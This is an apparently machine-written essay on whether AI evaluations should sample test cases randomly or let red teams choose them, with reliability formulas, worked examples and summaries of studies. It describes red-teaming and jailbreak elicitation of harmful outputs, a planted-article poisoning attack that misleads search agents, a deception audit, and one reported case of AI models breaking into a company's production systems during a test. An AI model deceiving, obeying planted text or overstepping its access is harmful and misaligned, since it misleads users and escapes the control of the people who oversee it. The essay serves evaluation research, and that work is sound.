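# Should AI evaluations sample test cases randomly or let adversaries choose them?

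## How test cases are chosen and what a test result is about

In an AI evaluation, people run an AI system on a set of inputs, judge the outputs and report how often the system failed. The set is always small compared with the inputs the system will receive after release, because a chatbot accepts any text a person can type, so testers have to choose which cases to include. They can draw cases at random from expected use, spread them over every part of the input space, or look for the ones most likely to make the system fail. Software engineers have compared these methods since the 1980s, and AI evaluators have adopted their terms and continue their disagreements.

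*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on how to evaluate language technology and lists the choice between typical cases and cases chosen to expose failures among 22 recurring concerns. The reviewed literature gives no single right answer, advising only that the choice should follow the purpose of the test. Two leading research venues, ACL and NeurIPS, ask authors to fill in a methods checklist, but neither checklist has an item on this choice.

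### Three ways to test a billing assistant

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes a customer-support assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads the company's policy documents and a summary of the customer's account, answers questions about bills, and recommends passing hard cases to a human. It cannot change the account.

Under random sampling, the company would test the assistant on requests drawn by lottery from its logs. Common requests would appear often and odd ones rarely. Software engineers call this operational testing.

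In partition testing, testers divide possible requests into classes, for example by type of dispute, language and customer circumstances, and then test a few cases from each class, including classes that customers rarely use.

With adversarial selection, a person or another program writes requests meant to cause a failure. For example, they might try to get the assistant to reveal private account information or report an open dispute as resolved. AI developers usually call this red teaming.

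The assistant is the same in all three exercises, but the share of failed cases could differ enormously between them.

### Inputs, profiles and failure pockets

Most of the precise definitions come from Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*. The input domain is the set of all possible inputs to the system. For an interactive program, they treat a whole sequence of inputs from a fresh start as one input. For the billing assistant, one input would be a conversation. In Zhao's version, a conversation begins with a new dispute and ends with an adequate answer, a handover to a human, the customer giving up, or a preset length limit.

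The operational profile, written Q, gives each input t its probability Q(t) of turning up in actual use. These probabilities add up to one. The failure set contains every input on which the system fails, and the overall failure probability is the combined probability of those inputs:

θ = Σ Q(t), summed over all inputs t in the failure set.

The pass rate in actual use is 1 − θ. The failure probability θ depends on which inputs the system fails on and how often users send those inputs. Two companies can therefore run the same assistant and see different failure probabilities because their customers ask different things.

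A test result also depends on who decides what counts as a failure. Frankl and colleagues assume that testers notice every failure and never raise a false alarm, which is a generous assumption for conversations. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) had different AI judges check the same 120 conversations with one model for deception, and the pass rate ranged from 80 to 95 percent depending on the judge.

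Failures tend to come in groups. A failure pocket is a group of related inputs on which the system fails, such as all disputes that involve a refund in a foreign currency. Testing researchers call it a failure region, and Frankl and colleagues define it as the exact set of failing inputs that some change to the program would fix. They advise against the word "fault", the standard engineering term for a bug, because two teams who debug the same program may make different changes and so list different faults. Everyone can still agree on which inputs failed.

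Each pocket has two probabilities attached to it. Its failure rate is the chance that one input drawn from actual use falls in the pocket. Its detection rate is the chance that one test case falls in it, given how the testers pick their cases. If V(t) is the probability that a tester picks input t, then for a pocket F:

failure rate q = Σ Q(t) over t in F  
detection rate d = Σ V(t) over t in F

Users determine q, how often a failure comes up in use, while testers determine d, how often testing detects it. Random sampling from the operational profile makes d equal to q. Adversarial testers try to raise d far above q, and they succeed if they guess correctly where the system is weak. A tester who never thinks of foreign-currency refunds will detect none of the failures there, however many customers run into them.

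### A result belongs to the distribution behind it

The share of failures in a test sample estimates the failure probability under the distribution the testers sampled from. Applying that estimate to any other distribution requires an assumption linking the two. Frankl and colleagues write that if testers select cases in any way other than by the operational profile (the distribution of inputs in use), the chance of hitting a failure in the test bears "no necessary relation" to the chance of failure in use.

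Kaur (2026) gives a short proof in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that test data alone put no upper limit on the probability of failure in use. Suppose a system fails on one set of inputs and no others, and that these inputs almost never appear in the test distribution but make up almost all of what users enter. The test will then very probably find no failures, yet nearly every user will meet one. Nothing in the test data rules this case out. The case is extreme, but milder versions are easy to imagine, such as a test set in English for a system whose customers mostly write in Spanish.

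In their deception audit, Fogliato and colleagues crossed six kinds of deceptive behaviour with four conversational situations and wrote five scenarios for each of the 24 combinations. The tested model passed in 82 percent of the 120 conversations. When the researchers used a different AI to play the user, the same model passed in more than 90 percent. Both figures describe conversations that the audit's design produced. Running more of them would measure the same quantity more precisely, but a claim about real traffic would still need what the researchers call a "sampling or bridging argument".

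The mix of inputs alone can change a score substantially. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 percent on another. A user who sends four questions of the first kind for every one of the second would see about 84 percent correct, and a user with the reverse proportions would see about 62 percent. Neither mix came from real users. The evaluation was part of *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which had no usage data and used the sizes of the benchmark datasets in place of the operational profile.

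The US standards agency NIST makes a related distinction between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". The trade publication ExecutiveGov explains the first as performance on a fixed set of questions and the second as performance across a broader population of similar questions. Even generalized accuracy may not match accuracy on the questions users ask, because those may not resemble the benchmark's.

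Researchers can partly measure how far apart the two distributions are in practice. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a standard measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries. This is good evidence that the benchmarks do not resemble ordinary use, though their designers never intended them to. The comparison does not show how closely they resemble real attackers' requests, because no large public collection of those requests exists.

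Linking assumptions are often reasonable. A company that samples last month's logs assumes that next month's will be similar. A partition tester who knows how common each class is in use can weight the class results accordingly, but this assumes that the tested cases are typical of their class. These assumptions become a problem when a published pass rate depends on them and nobody has written them down.

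### Finding failures and assessing what remains

People test a system to find failures that developers can then fix, or to assess how good it already is. Frankl and colleagues call the first debug testing and the second operational testing, and Zhao compares them to driving lessons and the driving exam. An instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while an examiner follows a set route to decide whether the learner is fit to drive. Watching only the manoeuvres that go badly would tell the examiner little about that.

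A tester who wants to assess a system makes no assumption about whether a given input will fail, and selects it as often as users would enter it. Each failure then appears in the test results in proportion to how much it lowers the pass rate. A tester who wants to find failures selects an input because it seems likely to fail, regardless of how often users would enter it.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, expected tests that look for failures to have little in common with tests that build confidence. Peculiar inputs are good at provoking failures but don't represent daily operation, while representative inputs may rarely cause a failure. In their account, partition testing can serve either purpose. Classes that cover everything in the specification help build confidence, and classes drawn tightly around a component the programmer distrusts help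 find failures.

Estimating how often a system fails and finding failures to fix are overlapping aims. A failure found by random sampling also gives developers something to fix, and testers can correct for a sample that deliberately over-represents risky cases if they know by how much. A measure called the delivered failure probability combines both aims. It is the chance that the system still fails in use after developers have fixed what testing found.

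### When the same prompt gets different answers

Frankl and colleagues assume that a program behaves the same way each time it is given the same input. Language models generally break this assumption. A model builds its answer piece by piece, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model should always take the most probable piece, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services can still return different answers to the same input.

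An input therefore no longer simply passes or fails. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of a prompt as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If e(t) is the elicitation probability of input t, the overall failure probability becomes

θ = Σ Q(t) · e(t), summed over the whole input domain,

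and the older formula is the special case in which every e(t) is either 0 or 1. A pocket is now a group of inputs with a raised elicitation probability, and how often it causes trouble depends on both how often users enter it and how often the model then misbehaves.

Jones and colleagues found many prompts with elicitation probabilities above zero but below 0.01, including prompts that the model nearly always refused. If a prompt's elicitation probability is 0.01, the model passes a single test on it 99 times out of 100. But if users send that prompt 10,000 times, the model gives the bad answer about 100 times.

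A tester who asks each question once will misjudge some of them. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that this happens with 7.6 percent of prompts, and recommends at least three answers per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for release decisions. Among the prompts that produced any harmful answer in that study, the median number of tries needed to get one was two. That median excludes prompts that produce harmful answers too rarely to have done so during the runs, so it describes only the prompts where harmful answers are easier to elicit. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) also reports intermittent failures at cautious settings, and finds that models with similar benchmark scores can differ a good deal when testers repeat each prompt many times.

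When a test samples several answers to each prompt, evaluators must also choose whether to count prompts or answers. Kaur discusses a safety test that Anthropic published for its model Claude 2, with 328 prompts and five sampled answers to each. Four prompts, or 1.2 percent, led to an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. Users receive individual answers, but Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. If one harmful answer was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per answer could be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.2 percent.

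### An assistant with three failure pockets

Suppose a general-purpose assistant handles one million conversations a day and has exactly three failure pockets, which do not overlap. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every conversation in a pocket fails, so the elicitation probabilities there are all 1. Failures in pocket A are mild, such as a botched unit conversion. Those in B are serious, such as a dangerous drug dose, and those in C are catastrophic, such as usable instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands.

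| Pocket | Harm | Failure rate | Failures in use | Expected hits in 10,000 random conversations | Chance that the sample misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mild | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 a day | 10 | 0.00005 |
| B | Serious | 1 in 100,000 | 10 a day | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| C | Catastrophic | 1 in 10 million | 1 every ten days | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The failure rates add up to θ = 0.0010101, which gives a pass rate of about 99.9 percent. The last column is (1 − q)^10,000, where q is the pocket's failure rate. A random sample of 10,000 conversations will estimate the pass rate well, but about nine times in ten it will contain no failures from B or C, so the developers will see about ten failures, all of them mild.

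Suppose a red-teamer suspects the weakness behind C and writes prompts that land in it one time in fifty. The detection rate is then 0.02, or 200,000 times the failure rate, and the chance that 200 attempts would all miss C is only about 2%. The red-teamer would probably report about four catastrophic failures in 200 attempts. Nobody could tell from that report how often users will encounter C, which could be every day or once in a century.

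The pass rate is also a poor guide to C. If the developers removed that pocket, the pass rate would rise only from 99.89899 to 99.89900 percent, because a weapon recipe and a botched unit conversion each count as one failure.

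## The case for sampling from expected use

A random sample would probably find only one of the assistant's three failure pockets, the mild one that users meet most often. The engineers who first argued for random sampling thought such frequent failures were the right place to start. Harlan Mills and colleagues at IBM built the idea into a development method called Cleanroom, and John Musa developed a similar approach at AT&T. *Cleanroom Software Certification* traces both to older industries, which certify a product by testing random samples of it under typical conditions of use.

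Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987) argued in *Cleanroom Software Engineering* that statistical testing suits software, even though an ordinary program that fails under certain conditions will fail under them every time. They wrote that "the statistics come from the usage of the software", because the program is fixed but nobody knows which input will arrive next. The same reasoning applies to language models, whose answers to the same input can also vary.

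### Most faults hardly ever cause a failure

The Cleanroom school's main evidence came from Edward Adams, who traced the failure reports for nine major IBM products. In *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control*, Cobb and Mills (1990) grouped Adams's data by the average time the software would run before a given fault caused a failure.

| Average running time before a failure | Share of all fixes | Share of failures users see |
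|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two rarest groups of faults accounted for 61.6 percent of the fixes but only 2.9 percent of the failures, while the two most frequent groups accounted for 1.4 percent of the fixes and 53.7 percent of the failures. In Zhao's example, removing a hundred faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years on average prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes one every five years prevents 0.2.

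Cobb and Mills calculated that the next fix found by sampling from use would lengthen the time between failures 21 times as much as the next fix found by coverage testing, which aims to exercise every path through the program. They assumed that coverage testing is as likely to find a rare failure as a frequent one. That assumption seems too harsh on coverage testing, because a fault that users often trigger may well affect many inputs and so be easier for a coverage tester to find. The lopsided pattern in the table is better supported, because it was nearly the same in all nine products, with the rarest group accounting for 31 to 34 percent of the fixes in each.

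Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two British reliability researchers, made the argument more cautiously in their paper with Frankl and Hamlet. They wrote that a tester who hunts for bugs may spend a lot of effort on failures that almost never happen in use, while one who samples from use tends to find the most frequent failures first. They measured a bug's importance only by how often it causes failures, but acknowledged that the consequences can vary greatly and suggested applying their results to each level of severity separately.

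Cleanroom took the idea to an extreme. Developers checked their code by mathematical argument and did not run or even compile it. A separate team then tested it on randomly drawn cases. One research project ran 989 cases, saw 36 failures and certified a reliability of 0.9978. Only 96.4 percent of the cases passed, so the certified figure must also reflect repairs made during testing. Cleanroom teams used a formula to predict how much each round of repairs had improved the software, so the certified figure depended on the formula's accuracy. Frankl and colleagues thought the case studies had not settled whether Cleanroom worked better than ordinary debugging. They also report that experienced developers of systems such as flight-control software found the idea of giving up debugging deeply disturbing.

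### Building a profile and drawing from it

*Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes a method for working out how people will use a system. Musa argued that if tests follow this pattern of use, the most-used operations will have had the most testing even if a deadline cuts testing short.

Musa's StickyMinds article, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, uses a disguised AT&T product called Fone Follower, which forwards telephone calls, as an example. The team lists the system's operations, such as entering a phone number or processing a fax call, estimates how often each will occur, and divides the test cases in the same proportions. Fax calls made up 17 percent of expected use, so they received 85 of the 500 test cases. Within each operation, testers group inputs that the program should handle in the same way and choose among the groups with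 equal probability. The team also gives extra weight to critical operations.

These last two steps depart from pure random sampling. Users may not choose among the groups equally often, and extra weight on critical operations makes them appear more often in the test than in use. The raw share of failures therefore slightly distorts the estimated failure rate unless testers correct for both. Musa wanted the profile to guide development as well as measure the result, and probably thought this distortion was acceptable.

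Conversations are harder to sample because each message depends on what came before. Cobb and Mills recommend a Markov model, which lists the situations a user can be in and the probability of moving from each one to the next. After the billing assistant's first answer, for example, 60 percent of customers might accept it, 30 percent might ask a follow-up question and 10 percent might demand a human. Testers start at the opening message and pick each next step at random, using these probabilities, until the conversation ends.

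A company with good logs can sample past conversations directly instead of modeling expected use. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) cites the example of Pinterest, which uses a daily random sample to estimate how much content breaks its rules.

### An interval for 12 failures in 4,000 conversations

Suppose the billing company draws 4,000 of its assistant's conversations at random, and reviewers find 12 failures. The estimated failure rate p is 12/4,000, or 0.3 percent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error, which measures how much such an estimate varies from one sample to another:

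SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.003 × 0.997/4,000) ≈ 0.00086

The 95 percent confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × SE, or 0.13 to 0.47 percent. If the company repeated the test many times, about 95 percent of the intervals should contain the true rate. For a company with 100,000 conversations a month, the interval corresponds to between 130 and 470 failures a month. The formula is approximate when there are so few failures, and an exact binomial calculation gives 0.16 to 0.52 percent. A test that finds no failures needs a different method, because the formula would give a standard error of zero.

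The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent. Suppose instead that they came from 400 customers with ten conversations each. A customer with an unusual account may hit the same problem again and again, so ten conversations with one customer tell the company less than ten with different customers. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) brings to language-model evaluation:

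design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the average number of conversations per customer, and ρ measures how strongly results for the same customer are correlated. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8, so the 4,000 conversations carry about as much information as 1,430 independent ones. The best estimate is still 0.3 percent, but the standard error grows by a factor of √2.8, or about 1.67, and the interval widens to between 0.02 and 0.58 percent.

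Miller's method does not require guessing ρ. For every pair of test items in the same group, the analyst multiplies the two items' distances from the average score, then adds the sum of these products, divided by n², to the squared standard error. Items that fail together make the sum larger. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this correction raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points, making the test only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the error grew by only 10 percent, so the size of the correction is hard to guess in advance. According to *GYROval*, the method tends to understate the error when there are fewer than about 50 groups.

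These methods are old, but evaluators have been slow to use them. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library that calculates clustered standard errors automatically, and criticizes the field for still mostly reporting scores without error bars.

Several answers to the same prompt also form a group. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question four times halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Asking four times as many questions would cut it by three quarters, so a company with plenty of logs usually does better to draw new conversations than to repeat prompts.

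### More data does not cure a biased sample

In many companies, a conversation reaches a human reviewer because a customer complained or an automatic filter flagged it. Kawano and colleagues tested how this kind of selection affects estimates of average satisfaction, using PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations in which users had rated every response from 1 to 100. They made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be picked as the others, then calculated average satisfaction as if the sample were random. The bias persisted as the sample grew, while the 95 percent intervals narrowed around the wrong value. As a result, the intervals contained the true average much less than 95 percent of the time.

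The strongest reason to insist on random selection is that it requires no model of how conversations entered the sample. When complaints and flags shape the sample, an analyst could try to model their effect, but Kawano and colleagues point out that the graded conversations alone cannot show whether the model is right. A probability sample avoids this problem because the company knows every conversation's chance of selection.

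Random samples can also make cheap AI judges more useful. In a method called prediction-powered inference, an AI judge scores every logged conversation and people grade a random sample of them. The analyst measures the judge's average error on the sample and subtracts it from the judge's overall result. If the judge marks 0.5 percent of all the conversations as failures but overcounts by 0.2 percentage points in the sample, the corrected estimate is 0.3 percent. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the human-graded sample is random.

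### Failures that nobody predicted

Random sampling can reveal weaknesses that nobody suspects, whereas adversarial testers have to guess where the system is weak. Suppose 1 percent of billing conversations concern refunds in a foreign currency, the assistant gets a fifth of them wrong, and nobody at the company suspects a problem. A random sample of 4,000 billing conversations should contain about eight of these failures, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 3,000. Somebody still has to read the failures and notice what they have in common. A sample of this size would also probably miss failures as rare as the dangerous drug doses in the earlier example.

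*How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) compares random selection with more sophisticated ways of choosing a small subset of a large benchmark to measure average performance. The more sophisticated methods use earlier models' results to pick questions meant to represent the rest. For each subset, the paper reports the smallest accuracy gap between two models at which the subset ranked them correctly at least 80 percent of the time.

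On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, ten questions chosen by the tinyBenchmarks method could distinguish models 12.5 points apart, while ten random questions could distinguish only models at least 20 points apart. With 500 questions, both methods could distinguish models 2 points apart. Random selection became competitive at around 250 questions on the three larger benchmarks in the study. Another method, Anchor Points, did best at the smallest sizes but worst at 1,000 questions, probably because some of its questions had to represent very large groups while others represented only themselves.

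Clever selection therefore helps most when the test is too small to tell similar models apart. It also depends on new models resembling old ones. Kawano and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Zhang and colleagues in which no selection method consistently beat a random subset once the tested model was more accurate than the models used to design the selection. But the random subsets were drawn from benchmark questions rather than real use, and the selection methods were meant to pick representative questions, so the results don't count against choosing questions that are likely to cause failures.

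### When use is unknown, changing or hostile

In *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, Hamlet (1985) objected that testers cannot sample from a usage profile they do not know, and that a wrong profile gives wrong predictions. Software often passes realistic tests and then fails badly on live data. Hamlet also argued that a large program may be a collection of special cases, so that good behaviour in one part is no evidence of good behaviour in another.

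A random sample can estimate the overall failure rate even if every input is a special case, just as a poll can work when voters have nothing in common. The special-cases objection is therefore too broad, though it does count against a claim that some rarely used feature works.

Musa says in the StickyMinds article that the data for an unknown usage profile usually exist somewhere. An earlier release or a similar product may have usage records, and a new product normally has a business case that estimates how much people will use each function. Musa adds that even a profile with errors is far better than none, but offers no measurements to support this.

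A small pilot can provide a first profile of use, and *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses a standard statistical model to show how far to trust it. If m of M logged requests fall in a class, the model puts that class's share of use between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight given to prior beliefs. With s = 2, 5 of 50 requests gives a range of 9.6 to 13.5 percent. With 500 of 5,000, both ends are about 10 percent. The range reflects only the influence of prior beliefs. It doesn't include ordinary sampling error, and pilot users may differ from later customers in ways that can't be detected with any formula.

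The way people use an assistant also changes after release. In the refund example, about 8 of the 12 failures came from the 1 percent of conversations about foreign currency. If the company expands abroad and that share rises to 10 percent, the overall failure rate will rise from 0.3 to about 2.1 percent, far above the top of the interval, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The usual remedy is to keep drawing fresh samples from recent traffic, as Pinterest does. This detects a change soon after it happens but cannot predict it. Old logs are also limited as a test of a new model, because users wrote their later messages in response to the old model's answers. This limit remains even if the company replays past conversations with the new model, as OpenAI has done.

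Attackers are part of real use as well. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* separates reliability, which researchers can study under ordinary use, from security, which requires an explicit account of who might attack and how. Zhao likewise wants a separate argument for security. In terms of the profile, this means treating attackers as their own component. If a is the share of conversations that come from attackers, then

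θ = (1 − a) × θ(ordinary users) + a × θ(attackers).

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack and 40 percent of attacks succeed. Attacks then add 0.004 percentage points to the failure rate, or about four failures per 100,000 conversations. An overall rate of 0.3 percent, or 300 failures, would hide those four, so the company should report the attack success rate separately from the overall failure rate.

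The attackers' rate is hard to estimate because attackers, unlike most ordinary customers, look for inputs that make the assistant fail, repeat the ones that work and share them with others. A random sample of last month's attacks measures how well the assistant resisted those attacks, but one new technique could make that figure obsolete within a day.

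## The case for letting adversaries choose

Security engineers start with the attacker, the kind of user that random sampling handles worst. *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) contrasts Murphy's computer, which goes wrong by accident, with Satan's computer, which an opponent controls and which gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment. The security writer Bruce Schneier adopted the phrase "Satan's computer", and wrote in his foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* (2001) that engineers who face such an opponent have to work out "how something can be made to not work".

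Many ordinary software testers think similarly. *The Psychology of Testing*, a section of the textbook *The Art of Software Testing*, defines testing as running a program "with the intent of finding errors", because people who set out to show that a program has none will unconsciously steer towards that result. The testing expert Boris Beizer complained that Cleanroom, which tests software by simulating normal use, led to "false confidence". Frankl and colleagues wrote that only a small minority of companies tested this way in 1998, but also that nobody had really proved that hunting for bugs was the better way to find them.

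AI red teams inherited this outlook. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. The team's testers play both attackers and ordinary users who run into problems by accident.

### Severe failures are too rare for an affordable sample

In the example of the assistant with three failure pockets, pocket C contained weapon instructions and came up once in 10 million conversations. A random sample would need about 30 million conversations, a month of the assistant's traffic, to have a 95 percent chance of including one such failure, and somebody would have to judge all of them. A red-teamer who reaches pocket C once in fifty attempts would need about 150 attempts for the same chance.

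The Cleanroom school would answer that failures this rare hardly matter. That is reasonable for mild failures, but in Adams's data every failure counts equally, however much harm it did. A single serious failure can do real damage. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example in which OpenAI models, during a cybersecurity test, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

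So the argument is sound for severe failures if the search finds them more often than random sampling would, but the red-teamer's rate of one in fifty was an assumption.

### DeepMind's comparison of search and random testing

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much a search for failures could improve on random testing in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). They tested two kinds of simulated agent, both trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that started in a random standing pose, and failed if the body fell over.

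The random tester drew starting conditions (tracks or poses) from the usual distribution until the agent failed. The finished agents failed too rarely to show which conditions were dangerous, so the researchers used records from earlier in training, when the agents had failed more often, to train a program that predicted the chance of failure from given starting conditions. The adversary drew many starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

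| Agent | Random testing: runs to first failure | Adversary: runs to first failure | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) | 3,100 times |

The figures are medians for five separately trained agents, with the range in brackets. The humanoid had trained for just under 300,000 runs, and a random tester would have needed more runs than that for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall. A developer who could run fewer random tests would probably have concluded that the agent never fell.

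The gain in time was smaller, because training the predictor takes time. Random testing took about 77 hours to find a humanoid failure. The adversarial method took six minutes of searching plus 70 minutes of training, so it was about 61 times faster. In another test, the researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no failure in 36 of them, even after 500,000 runs, so it could not rank those 36. The adversarial method selected a version more than three times as robust as the one random testing selected.

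This adversary could choose only starting conditions that the agent might ordinarily meet, so nobody could dismiss the failures as artificial, as they could with many red-team prompts. The method assumes that a fully trained agent fails in ways related to its failures during training. A simpler adversary, which replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, often beat random testing too, but it found no failures in one humanoid agent that could still fall.

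Researchers soon applied adaptive search to real driving software. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argued that proving a car's safety on the road would take billions of miles of driving. They used simulated traffic to find and rank failures of OpenPilot, a commercial driving system from Comma AI. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), which covers similar work on cars and aircraft, separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. A method that is good at finding failures can still be bad at estimating their probability. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that some search-based estimates can dangerously underestimate the probability of a rare failure without any sign of error.

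Language models have turned out to be harder. Xun and colleagues drew 50 million responses from a small model to each of 20 prompts to learn what rare behaviours, such as swearing, look like when they arise naturally. They then compared ways of producing the same behaviours with less compute. Giving the model a written instruction took little compute, but the results differed a lot from the natural examples. Training the model on natural examples came closer but took about a million model runs, most of them to collect the examples. Even in this simple setting with fixed prompts, no method matched the natural examples closely while using little compute. A red team can therefore find a rare failure and still have a poor idea of what it will look like when users encounter it.

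### What one reproduced failure proves

Lecture notes from Old Dominion University quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing "can show the presence of errors, but never their absence". One leaked account number disproves the claim that a billing assistant never reveals private data, but a million conversations without a leak would not prove it. Letting adversaries search for a particular disaster is a more direct test of whether it is possible than sampling cases randomly.

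Failures in language models are harder to prove than traditional security flaws, which Bullwinkel and colleagues note are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to grade by severity. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, testers may not know how likely it is to do so again, why it worked or which other prompts would work too. They may not even agree that the answer was harmful. Repeating the prompt helps only to measure how often it produces the failure. Microsoft's team, for example, ran each prompt 50 times when it tested an image generator for gender bias. Testers should also confirm that the failure occurs in the complete product, because its filters may block an attack that works on the model alone.

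An objection that is harder to answer is that every language model can probably be made to fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. If so, testers know before they begin that failure is possible, and another example adds little. They learn more from details such as how much harm the output could do and how much effort it took to get. A weapon recipe that an amateur obtains in an afternoon should worry a developer far more than one that took specialists a year.

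### Attackers go where the system is weak

Anderson and Needham describe a fraud against one of Britain's largest banks. The bank wanted its cash machines to keep working while its central computer was busy overnight, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with the equipment to rewrite cards noticed this, withdrew money from other people's accounts and taught the trick to others. A random sample of withdrawals from the month before the fraud began would almost certainly have contained no rewritten card. The failure rate rose because somebody had found the flaw, although the bank's system had not changed.

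In the notation of the earlier sections, ordinary customers determine Q(t) by what they need, whether or not the system fails on input t. Attackers pick t because the system fails on it, so Q now depends on the failure set. If a prompt that lands in pocket C circulated online and one conversation in 10,000 copied it, catastrophic failures would rise from one every ten days to 100 a day. Repairs are also harder to value, because closing a pocket ends the accidental failures in it, but attackers may simply move to another.

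*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) treats attackers as part of a system's operating environment and tentatively proposes measuring security by effort instead of time. Effort would include the attacker's money, time, skill and experience. A system's security would then be the average effort needed for the next breach, or the chance that it withstands an attack involving a given amount of effort. Converting this into breaches per year requires a forecast of how much effort attackers will put in, which is hard to get and differs from one application to another.

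Microsoft's red team has a similar aim in practice. Bullwinkel and colleagues want an attack to take far more money and effort than it is worth to the attacker, and they judged in early 2025 that most models still took little of either to break.

The failure rate for ordinary customers may hold steady for months, so some defenders of adversarial testing go too far when they say that an average over use describes nothing stable. Their objection does apply to the attackers' part of the traffic, but adversarial results are unstable there too, because a flaw that took a red team six weeks to find will take the next person a few minutes once somebody publishes it.

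### One false article at the top of the search results

Attackers don't have to be users. An assistant that searches the web also reads text that strangers wrote. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested how much damage one of those strangers could do. They built four invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. AI agents had to answer 587 questions about these worlds by searching and reading, and each agent tried every question ten times.

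The adversary controlled a single article, which contained detailed false claims tailored to the question's topic and appeared first in the results of the agent's first search. The adversary could not change the question, the other articles or any later search. The agent could use its search and reading tools for up to 100 rounds. In one example, at least four independent articles gave the maximum fine under an invented law as $2.5 million, while the planted article cited a made-up study and gave $8.7 million.

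| System | Correct in the standard condition | Correct with the planted article |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models got almost nothing right in either condition. The questions were answerable, since people using the same search tool scored 98 percent without the planted false article and 93 percent with it. This check covered only 50 questions from one world. GPT-5 used its tools about as often with the false article present (6.6 times per question on average) as without it (6.5), although the instructions told every agent to be sceptical and to compare sources.

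Because the two conditions differed only in the planted article, the experiment is good evidence that the article caused the drop. It covered six OpenAI models that are no longer current, running with basic instructions and no extra checking tools. It also didn't measure how often real attackers reach the top of a search page. If they did so for one question in a hundred, GPT-5's overall accuracy would fall only from 65.1 to about 64.6 percent. A random sample could easily miss a drop that small, and attackers could make it larger by reaching the top for more questions.

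### Uses that nobody can forecast

Anderson and Needham end by suggesting that practice against Satan's computer may also help engineers with Murphy's. For AI testing, this means that a hard search for weaknesses could prepare a developer for changes in ordinary use as well as for attacks. A simple inequality supports the idea. The overall failure probability is an average of the elicitation probabilities e(t), and an average cannot exceed its largest term:

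θ = Σ Q(t) · e(t) ≤ max e(t), for every possible profile Q.

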